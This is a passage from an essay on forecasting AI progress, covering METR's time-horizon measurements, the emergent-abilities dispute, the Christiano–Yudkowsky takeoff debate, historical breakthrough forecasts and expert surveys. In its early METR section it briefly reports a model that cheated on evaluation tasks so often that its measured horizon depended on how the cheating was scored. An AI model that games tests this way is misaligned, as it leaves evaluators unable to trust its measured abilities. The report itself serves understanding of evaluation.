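Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put o3, then one of the strongest models, at around 110 minutes. They also saw signs that growth had sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more long tasks, gave the same long-run doubling time but faster recent growth. The last row of the table comes from METR's 20 November 2026 update, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

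| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 11 hours and 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. It estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its result depended on how METR scored the cheating. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted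 as success. METR considered none of these numbers robust.

The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal, citing The Information, writes that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But the steady curve is for work that a computer can check, and the models did worse when METR tried tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

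METR's earlier follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. It found that time horizons followed similar exponential trends across domains but differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model can improve smoothly at everything and still be years further along in one area than in another.

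### Twelve hours or seventy minutes

Huxiu reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could work for about 12 hours at 50% reliability but only about 70 minutes at 80%. METR's data do not support this. The numbers match METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from seven months earlier. Metavert found no entry for Astra or any other recent model in METR's data file on 6 October. Huxiu or its source probably attributed the Opus 4.6 numbers to Astra.

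The drop is real, and larger than a constant failure rate would produce. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, its chance of success would halve with every additional 12 hours, and its 80% horizon would be 12 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 3.9 hours. Opus 4.6's was only 70 minutes. The next table compares METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6 with the curve that a constant failure rate would give.

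| Task length | METR's fitted curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% | 99% |
| 70 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |

Opus 4.6 does worse on short tasks and better on very long ones than a constant failure rate would predict. So the low 80% figure suggests that length is only a rough guide to difficulty. If a model reliably passes some tasks of every length and reliably fails others, as GPT-5 did, its average success rate will start to fall early and then decline slowly. The figure doesn't show that the agent becomes more error-prone as the hours pass, since that would make it do worse on the long tasks.

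Part of the drop also comes from the way METR fits the curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the formula assigns these failures such a low probability that they flatten the whole fitted curve. METR tested this by assuming that Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed results were better than the real ones, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. With a constant failure rate, a model with a 9-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so most of the discrepancy disappears. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably lower the 80% figure further.

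An employer who needs the model to succeed four times out of five still has to give it much shorter tasks than the headline figure suggests. But the ratio between 12 hours and 70 minutes is not a precise fact about the model.

### How steady improvement can look sudden

On long tasks, gradual gains in reliability can produce an abrupt rise in the success rate. Suppose a task has 100 independent steps and a mistake at any step ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p^100. At 90% reliability per step, it almost never succeeds. At 99% it succeeds about once in three attempts, and at 99.9% about nine times in ten.

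The table shows the same task with an agent whose error rate halves with each release:

| Release | Errors per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 8% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.63% | 53% |
| 6 | 0.31% | 73% |

Suppose an AI system makes half as many errors with each release. Someone who counted the errors would see steady improvement, while someone who tested only the finished product would report that the first two releases were useless and that the ability appeared around the fourth. Both would be right, and neither would have found a sudden change inside the system.

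The arithmetic also explains how a time horizon can grow exponentially. An agent with 90% reliability per step has an even chance of completing about 7 steps. At 99% the figure is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. Each tenfold cut in the error rate allows tasks ten times as long, so halving the error rate at regular intervals doubles the horizon just as often.

A single failure rate fits real tasks poorly, as the Opus 4.6 results show. Agents can notice and fix their mistakes, while one bad assumption at the start can spoil everything that follows. But success rates will still stay low for a long time and then rise quickly on tasks where many things have to go right at once, which include most jobs that people would like to hand over entirely.

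### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this effect well before anyone measured time horizons. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. They plotted scores on dozens of tasks against the computation used to train each model. On many tasks, scores stayed near zero or near the level of random guessing, then rose sharply. Small versions of GPT-3, for instance, could hardly do simple arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, but the 13-billion-parameter version began to get it right.

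Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharp turns came mostly from the scoring. Many of the tasks gave no credit unless the whole answer was correct. If a model has to produce five digits and gets each one right with probability p, its score is p^5. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, while the average number of correct digits rises from 2.5 to 4 to 4.75.

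Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many characters were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly. With many more test questions, they also found that the small models scored above chance, which earlier tests had been too small to show. In a large public collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also produced "emergent" abilities in simple image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

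Wei and colleagues had already noted that requiring an exact match could hide gradual improvement, but that this would not explain every case. Later work gives them some support. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against how well each model predicted text, instead of against its size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, even under scoring rules that can register gradual improvement.

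In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and found that the ability then appeared at a smaller model size. By tracking how far this point moved, they could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would acquire the ability. So there may be warning signs even when scores without the extra training are flat, but people have to look for them, and the method cannot predict far ahead.

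Schaeffer and colleagues were right that many of the jumps in the original graphs came from the choice of measure, but a measure that shows a jump can still be valid. A bank can't use a program that gets only most of the digits in an account number right. Their work undermined the inference that a sudden rise in a score means a sudden change in the model.

### Smooth on which scale?

The time horizon treats every doubling as equal progress, which is also a scoring choice. Fithian (2026) tests this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He estimates from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes people. The relationship is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore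 much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. A model that crosses the flat region will appear to jump on METR's chart after only a small real improvement.

Lewis (2026) concludes more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those of a thermometer, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but it can't show how much better, so a graph of scores can't show whether a model was a leap or a small improvement.

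That is a serious problem for anyone who asks whether "ability" itself is growing smoothly, but less serious for narrower questions. Hours of human work are a meaningful measure to an employer, whatever they imply about intelligence, and the best models' horizon, measured in those hours, has kept doubling without a long stall or a hundredfold leap.

Smaller jumps are harder to rule out. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate rose from about 5 hours to 12. At the rate of progress since 2023, that rise would have taken about five and a half months, so the model was perhaps three months early. But the intervals overlap (2.7 to 10.4 hours for Opus 4.5 and 5.3 to 60.6 for Opus 4.6), so it may not have been early at all. Scores on individual tests can rise much faster. Astra's predecessors had low scores on ARC-AGI-3, while Astra's were nearly perfect in one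 set-up. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "a meaningful step change" in a comment that OpenAI published with the model.

People also disagree about whether the smooth curve describes real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with the results OpenAI and Google report for AI on their own staff's research tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. Some gap is expected, because METR has always warned that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. But if the two growth rates really differ, a chart of benchmark tasks will become more misleading each year about how close AI is to doing whole jobs.

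### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

The best-known argument over whether AI progress is smooth or sudden concerns takeoff, the process by which AI surpasses human ability. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, made the case for continuous progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that because many people are trying to build powerful AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse system before anyone builds one that transforms the world. People would use that earlier system because it would already be very useful, so the world would be changing quickly and visibly by the time the most powerful systems arrived.

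Christiano's test for his view was that world output should double over a four-year period before it doubles over a one-year period. He called this a "slow takeoff", although doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the oldest AI alignment institute, thinks abrupt change is much more likely. One of his main examples is human evolution. Human brains are about three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and built on much the same plan, but humans have a space programme and chimpanzees have nothing close to one. Another is the first nuclear reactor. As physicists added material, each neutron led on average to slightly more new neutrons, and nothing dramatic happened until that average passed one, when the reaction began to sustain itself and grow. AI that improves AI might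 behave similarly. Yudkowsky also expects regulation and slow-moving firms to keep AI from having much effect on the economy until very late, so the visible warning Christiano expects might never come.

Christiano replies to the first example that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology. Chimpanzees were under no particular pressure to become better engineers, so a small change in brains could release a lot of unused potential. AI developers, by contrast, constantly test for useful abilities and quickly exploit any they find. The reactor is a better analogy for Yudkowsky's view, because in a reactor a smooth change in the cause does produce an abrupt change in the effect. But whether the analogy fits AI depends on how AI research works. If researchers need computing power and long experiments as well as ideas, automating more of the thinking may speed up their work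 gradually.

When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question in late 2021, they had trouble finding anything to bet on, because their views mostly predict the same things until shortly before the end. The one case they found was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard. The result favours Yudkowsky's view, but only by about two to one, the ratio of their forecasts, and both men had thought it improbable.

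The record of software tasks favours Christiano. There were good reasons to expect a jump in 2025, when developers greatly increased the amount of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought this might bring a time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was somewhat faster than before, with the time horizon doubling about every 135 days, but there were no very large jumps. However, Yudkowsky never claimed that every graph would be jagged, so a smooth line up to 2026 is roughly what we would expect whether he or Christiano is right.

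Christiano's economic test is far from being met. World output grows by about 3% a year, a rate at which it takes more than twenty years to double. This doesn't count against his view as long as takeoff hasn't started, but it would if far more powerful AI arrived while growth was still ordinary.

The most relevant new evidence is about AI research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI's contribution is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid takeoff that some of them helped write. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers good enough to replace all its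 human ones.

Christiano's argument predicts a partial speed-up before full automation. If AI couldn't help with research until it could do all of it, there would have been no speed-up to measure in 2026. But Yudkowsky is concerned with what happens once AI progress becomes self-reinforcing, and research that already moves at double speed is closer to that point.

### Gradual progress can be fast

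Gradual progress comes in small steps, but it can still be fast. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows tenfold in just under a year. Suppose one person would call a system general AI once it could do a working day's task, another would require a week's task, and a third two weeks'. Smooth growth at this rate would meet all three standards within twelve months, without any release standing out from the one before. At the older doubling time of seven months, the same progress would take nearly two years.

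The same trend would take AI from a week's work to a month's work in about seven months, and to a year's work in about twenty months. These extrapolations are uncertain because they assume that the trend will hold for tasks far longer than METR has tested, and Fithian's results show that some doublings are harder than others. But institutions that need two years to write a rule or design a test could easily miss the whole change from a week's work to a year's, even if progress were continuous.

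### Whether gradual progress hides the crossing

Gradual progress probably makes general AI harder to recognise, because people notice contrasts. If each model is only slightly better than the last, anyone who was not convinced by the previous one has little reason to be convinced by this one, and the same will apply to the next. Random error makes the steps even harder to see. METR couldn't say with confidence that Opus 4.6 had a longer time horizon than Opus 4.5, even though its best estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than twice as long. A jump from four minutes to a week would have been clear despite the error.

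The opposing argument is that gradual progress supplies far more evidence. Each release is a new observation, people can try the intermediate systems on real work, and forecasters quickly find out when they are wrong. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By 5 March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Astra's time horizon of a working week later fell near the top of her range. In a sudden takeoff, she would not have had such a correction within two months, and might not have had one until it was too late to use.

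Both arguments are right, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Gradual progress is therefore good evidence of how fast AI is improving, but much poorer evidence of how capable it is at a given time. The long record can help people estimate roughly when general AI will arrive, but not judge whether the latest model is general AI.

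There is also less evidence for the longest tasks, where people need it most. METR's set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Long tasks are expensive to build and to time, and new models can soon do them. On 8 May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it published the replacement on 20 November. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would have more than tripled between those dates.

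## Can experts tell in advance that a breakthrough is close?

People who want to know when general AI will arrive can extrapolate a trend like METR's or ask the researchers working on it. In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that we can learn little from the researchers' answers, because a breakthrough can look as distant two years before it happens as it did fifty years before. He mainly wanted to persuade people not to wait for a sign that would make it socially acceptable to prepare. But his case depends on claims about forecasting, which we can compare with the historical record and with what forecasters have since said about AI.

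### Why a breakthrough may look distant until very late

Yudkowsky thinks that when experts say something is fifty years away, they usually mean that they can't see how to do it. Sometimes it really is fifty years away, but they would be just as baffled if the solution were two years off or if another group had already found it.

The date of a breakthrough depends on the group that knows the most, but most forecasts come from people with average knowledge of the field. Researchers outside the leading project don't know what its members have worked out, and Yudkowsky thinks they rarely allow for this.

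He also argues that experts judge how far away a breakthrough is by how hard their work feels with today's tools. In 2017 he asked on Twitter how far back you would have to go before one computer science graduate, using 2017 tools, could do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks back then. The most common answer was five years. Better tools make old problems easy, but experts don't notice their work getting easier, because their employers pay them to do whatever is still difficult.

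Yudkowsky's last piece of evidence comes from a conference where most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI would not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. One said a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were getting 50 or 60% of these right, and the panellist was confident that none would get 80 or 90% within two years. A few months later, a new method reached about 70%. The forecast seems to have held, but only just, since *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al.) dates the first scores above 90% to 2019.

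Yudkowsky concluded that the panellists had no real model of progress, since anyone who can say what will be impossible for ten years should easily be able to name something impossible for two. But the question was harder than that, because it asked for the *least* impressive impossible thing, which means finding the exact limit of the next two years' progress. A doctor who doesn't know exactly how far a patient with a broken leg will be able to walk next month can still be sure that the patient won't run a marathon. Still, the hesitation suggests that the panellists hadn't based their long-range view on a detailed picture of the next few years. The same doubt applies to people who are confident that general AI is near.

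### The Wright brothers in 1901

According to Yudkowsky, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. Two years later they built an aeroplane that flew. Wilbur recalled the remark in a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, which Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* reproduces. In another account, he recalled predicting that people would fly some day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. Orville remembered him saying "a thousand years", which *Not within a Thousand Years* treats as an exaggeration that developed as the story was retold. Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so "fifty years" and "not in our lifetime" mean much the same.

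All three are recollections, but Wilbur was certainly discouraged at the time. On 22 August 1901, just back from testing that summer's glider, he reported that the machine had turned in a way that completely upset the brothers' theories (Wright, 1901, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). He thought it very doubtful that they would return for more tests in October.

The glider also produced much less lift than the brothers had calculated. To find out why, they built a wind tunnel and tested dozens of model wings at many angles, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*. By mid-December they had traced the main error to Smeaton's coefficient, a number that engineers had trusted for almost 150 years. They ended the year sure of their results and ready to fly again.

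Wilbur's despair lasted about four months, and the brothers grew more confident over the next two years, before they flew in December 1903. This fits Yudkowsky's point about the best-informed group very well, since hardly anyone else knew what the wind tunnel had shown. It fits less well with the idea that success looks equally distant until the very end, because once the Wrights could measure what was wrong, they could see that they were getting closer.

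### Atomic energy from 1933 to 1939

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed as "moonshine" any claim that people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" and with present knowledge. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the remark in full, but some newspapers left out the condition. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reports him as saying only that experiments had proved hopes of using atomic energy to be moonshine.

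Yudkowsky writes that Rutherford was dismissing energy from nuclear fission, but nobody discovered fission until five years later. Rutherford was right about the machines he was discussing, which fired protons at atoms. Splitting a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. At one million electronvolts per proton, the machine used about six million times as much energy as it released.

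Rutherford also had some idea of what might change his mind. In January 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce many of them with little energy. Two years earlier the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had been more specific, saying that if anyone found a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them, "one is all set". Neither man said when this might happen. Niels Bohr thought in 1936 that the goal of using nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions.

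Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, is the best example of someone who saw the breakthrough coming. Rutherford's remark irritated him and made him think about the problem, and he realised that an element could sustain a chain reaction if it gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. He began filing patents in 1934 and assigned the one on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

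But Szilard didn't know which element would work. He tried beryllium, which was wrong, and his patent relied partly on particles that nobody had observed, so physicists had fair reasons to ignore it. In December 1938, after another candidate, indium, had failed, he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, the first clear evidence that uranium atoms split. Szilard had shown the most foresight, but he gave up just as others made the discovery he needed. In January he cabled the Admiralty to take back his request.

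Yudkowsky's other example is Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. Yudkowsky says that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The figure comes from Leo Szilard's recollection of a conversation early that year, which *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells. Fermi called the chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Yudkowsky's 90% expresses the same estimate, but it makes Fermi sound much more dismissive than saying he gave an unproven idea a ten per cent chance.

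Fermi didn't hold that view for long either. By March 1939 his group and Szilard's had both detected neutrons from splitting uranium, and Fermi was explaining the work to the US Navy. Yudkowsky also says from memory that in about 1940 Fermi thought nuclear power was fifty years off, but admits he has no source for this.

Governments soon heard the news. On 22 April a French team reported in *Nature* that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons (the right figure is about 2.5). Within a week, two chemists in Hamburg had written to the German War Office about a possible explosive, a British minister had asked colleagues to secure Belgian uranium, and German officials had decided to collect all the uranium in their country. Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, reached him on 11 October. The first chain reaction came three years later, and the bomb almost six.

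Despite these warnings, as Badash and colleagues show, most nuclear physicists in 1939 thought a weapon was too distant to examine closely, and that if anyone built one, it would be the next generation. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, believed nobody could make one. In spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235, not tons. Their calculation revived the British effort.

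Before fission was discovered, even Szilard couldn't say whether a nuclear chain reaction would ever work. Afterwards, physicists could list the remaining steps, such as separating uranium-235, and argue about how hard each would be.

### What a perfect forecaster would say

Suppose you roll a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Let E be the number of rolls you should expect to need. You always make one roll, and 19 times out of 20 you are then back where you started:

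E = 1 + (19/20)E, so E = 20

Earlier rolls of a 20-sided die don't affect later ones, so the expected wait for a 1 is still 20 rolls after ten failures or a hundred. It is also 20 just before the roll that comes up 1, when a forecaster who calculated it correctly would be wrong by 19 rolls.

By contrast, the forecast for a project with a known number of steps gets shorter as the work proceeds. If a tunnel has 20 sections left and the builders finish one a month, the forecast is 20 months at first and one month when a single section remains.

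Prediction is even harder if you don't know how many sides the die has. Suppose you think 20 and 200 are equally likely. You start by expecting 110 rolls. Each failure is more likely with the 200-sided die, so your estimate of the number of rolls remaining keeps going up. The table assumes that success comes at the twentieth roll or month.

| Rolls or months so far | 20-sided die | Tunnel with 20 sections | Die with 20 or 200 sides |
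|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 110 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 130 |
| 19 | 20 | 1 | 147 |

Bohr may have been reasoning well when he made his pessimistic remark about nuclear reactions in 1936. Each year of learning about them without finding a useful one was a reason to think that the goal was further away, so he could have become more pessimistic even as the discovery approached.

The die example also shows why a few striking stories cannot prove that experts forecast badly. If a technology has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is always fifty years, and the chance that it arrives within two years is about 4%. A forecaster who says "fifty years" about 100 such technologies should expect about four to arrive within two years. If a writer later quotes only those four forecasts, the forecaster will look bad even though the forecasts were sound.

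However, this doesn't show that experts can warn us of a breakthrough. If AI research is like the die, even perfect experts will give no notice, and Yudkowsky's practical advice stands. But experts should be able to see a breakthrough coming if the research is more like the tunnel.

### Choosing the examples fairly

Yudkowsky's examples are all of experts who thought a technology was further away than it was, but it's easy to find examples of the opposite. In 1900 the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps, and in January 1933 a headline based on the views of MIT's president said science was "ready to harness" the atom's energy. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals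 should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ and train them.

A fairer test would start from a list of technologies that someone chose without knowing how the forecasts turned out. I know of no such list for expert forecasts, but researchers have counted how often technologies leap ahead of their past trends.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measures jumps in years of past progress:

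- 20 of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more.
- 15 had a jump of a hundred years or more.
- 12 had a hundred-year jump that was also a clear break from a well-established trend. Ten events caused all of these.

AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats these shares as a rough upper limit. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If only a third of those would pass AI Impacts' strictest test, as the count's author supposes, the share is 8%, compared with 32% in AI Impacts' sample.

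Nuclear weapons are one of the ten events. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to become four times as powerful for their weight. The first atomic bombs were over two thousand times as powerful for their weight as earlier explosives, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. But chess programs never made even ten years of progress in a single jump between 1984 and 2018. Neither did image recognition in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a well-known contest and convinced many researchers that the method worked.

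A sudden jump in technology can sometimes be predicted. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that intercontinental missiles suddenly cut the time needed to send a weapon across the Atlantic to under half an hour, although rockets had been improving for years. Rockets could not affect this measure until they could fly that far, and a rocket with that range has to be very fast. Anyone who had followed the speed and range of rockets could plausibly have predicted the jump. There was no such trend to follow for nuclear weapons before 1939, because the physical process they depend on was unknown.

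### What AI researchers say when asked for a date

Katja Grace also led the survey that Yudkowsky used as evidence that AI researchers were guessing. In 2016 her team surveyed 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading conferences. The team asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this an even chance within 44 years. The team asked others, chosen at random, the same question about every *occupation*, and their answer was 121 years.

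Since occupations consist of tasks, the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. Yudkowsky explains the discrepancy by saying that people couldn't estimate the dates and gave numbers influenced by what sounded respectable. Another possible explanation is the order of the questions. The occupations group first gave dates for four particular jobs, and then for a job they thought machines would take over especially late. To be consistent, they then had to give an even later date for "all occupations".

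The order of the questions probably explains part of the gap, whether or not respectability also plays a role. But that doesn't make the dates more trustworthy. Someone with a clear idea of the remaining work would not change their estimate by 77 years because of a few earlier questions.

Grace and colleagues asked both questions again in 2022 and 2023 and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2023 survey included 2,778 researchers. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast put the chance at 50%.

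| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 2060 | about 2137 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines doing every task better than people hardly moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years in a single year, just after ChatGPT appeared. The gap between the answers to the two questions never closed. Headlines that give only the middle date, 2047, omit the 10% chance in the 2023 forecast that machines would do every task better by 2027. A researcher who agreed with that forecast could therefore still think that general AI might be four years away.

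More recent surveys ask about particular scenarios. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published the first results from a panel of AI experts it surveys regularly. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of very rapid progress by 2030, in which AI could outdo any human software engineer and do years of research in weeks or days.

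### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Forecasts of general AI are hard to score before it arrives, but many people have predicted the results of particular tests. In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best model then solved about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. The score in June 2022 was 50%, so almost four years of expected progress took less than one. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, Steinhardt also reports that progress was slower than predicted on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

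The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Three years later, it compared their forecasts with what had happened. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on MATH and on a broad test of knowledge, the superforecasters by more. But they did not underestimate progress in every technology, since they expected clean hydrogen to become cheaper than it did.

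These results partly support Yudkowsky, because well-informed people were badly surprised within a few years. But knowledge of the field helped, and the errors were much smaller than his historical examples suggest. Forecasts for MATH were off by about three years rather than fifty. Ajeya Cotra's central forecast of time horizons for 2026 was soon too low, but the results stayed within her range. People who extrapolate a measured trend seem to get useful warning about that trend.

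### Can anyone count the steps that remain?

AI developers in 2026 can forecast some of their progress. They know roughly how much computing power they will have next year, and METR's trend gives them a reasonable idea of how long a software task their models will be able to finish by then. Researchers working on atomic energy in 1936 had no comparable forecasts.

Nobody can count the steps that remain between current models and general AI. Models are still weak at long-term memory and at work that depends on judgement. More computing power and training may fix both, in which case experts might be able to estimate the time left from the rate of progress. Or researchers may need a new idea, which they could find next month or in twenty years. A forecast of general AI depends mostly on how likely the forecaster thinks each possibility is.

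People at the leading companies now think general AI is close. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected general AI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. On 25 November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI means a system that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can.

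By Yudkowsky's reasoning these are the people to ask, since they know what one of the leading projects has achieved. They also have a financial interest in being believed. However, in 2011 Legg wrote on his blog that he expected human-level AI in about 2028, largely because of the growth of computing power, and, unusually, he has stayed close to that date since. Someone who thought the chance of a breakthrough was the same every year, as with rolling a die, would have moved the date back each year. But many people made forecasts in 2011, and it's easy to pick out the one that now looks good.

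Yudkowsky expected the uncertainty of 2017 to last until very near the end, when even sober researchers might guess that general AI was only 10 or 15 years away. Hassabis predicts a much shorter wait. If general AI arrives by 2029, Yudkowsky will have been roughly right that researchers would call it close only near the end. Leading researchers will have started saying so much too early if it takes another twenty years.

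Even with an accurate forecast, people may not know when minimal AGI has arrived. Legg's 65% covers about 13 months, which works out to just under 8% a month if the chance is the same in each. On the day before minimal AGI arrived, someone who trusted that forecast completely would still expect to wait about a year.

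## Could one event convince everyone that general AI is near?

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that there is no fire alarm for general AI. He meant that no AI system will do something so impressive that everyone agrees general AI is close while there is still time to prepare. People might hope for such an event because forecasts leave the date very uncertain.

He expected plenty of evidence that general AI is near, but nothing that would make everyone act. He compared this evidence to smoke coming from under a door, which may or may not mean that the building is on fire.

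### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

The argument begins with people's fear of looking panicky. When they notice a possible danger, they try to seem calm while they check how others are reacting. The others are doing the same, so people who are privately worried take one another's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Yudkowsky thinks people also misread their own hesitation, believing they are unsure whether there is a fire when they are really worried that others may disagree.

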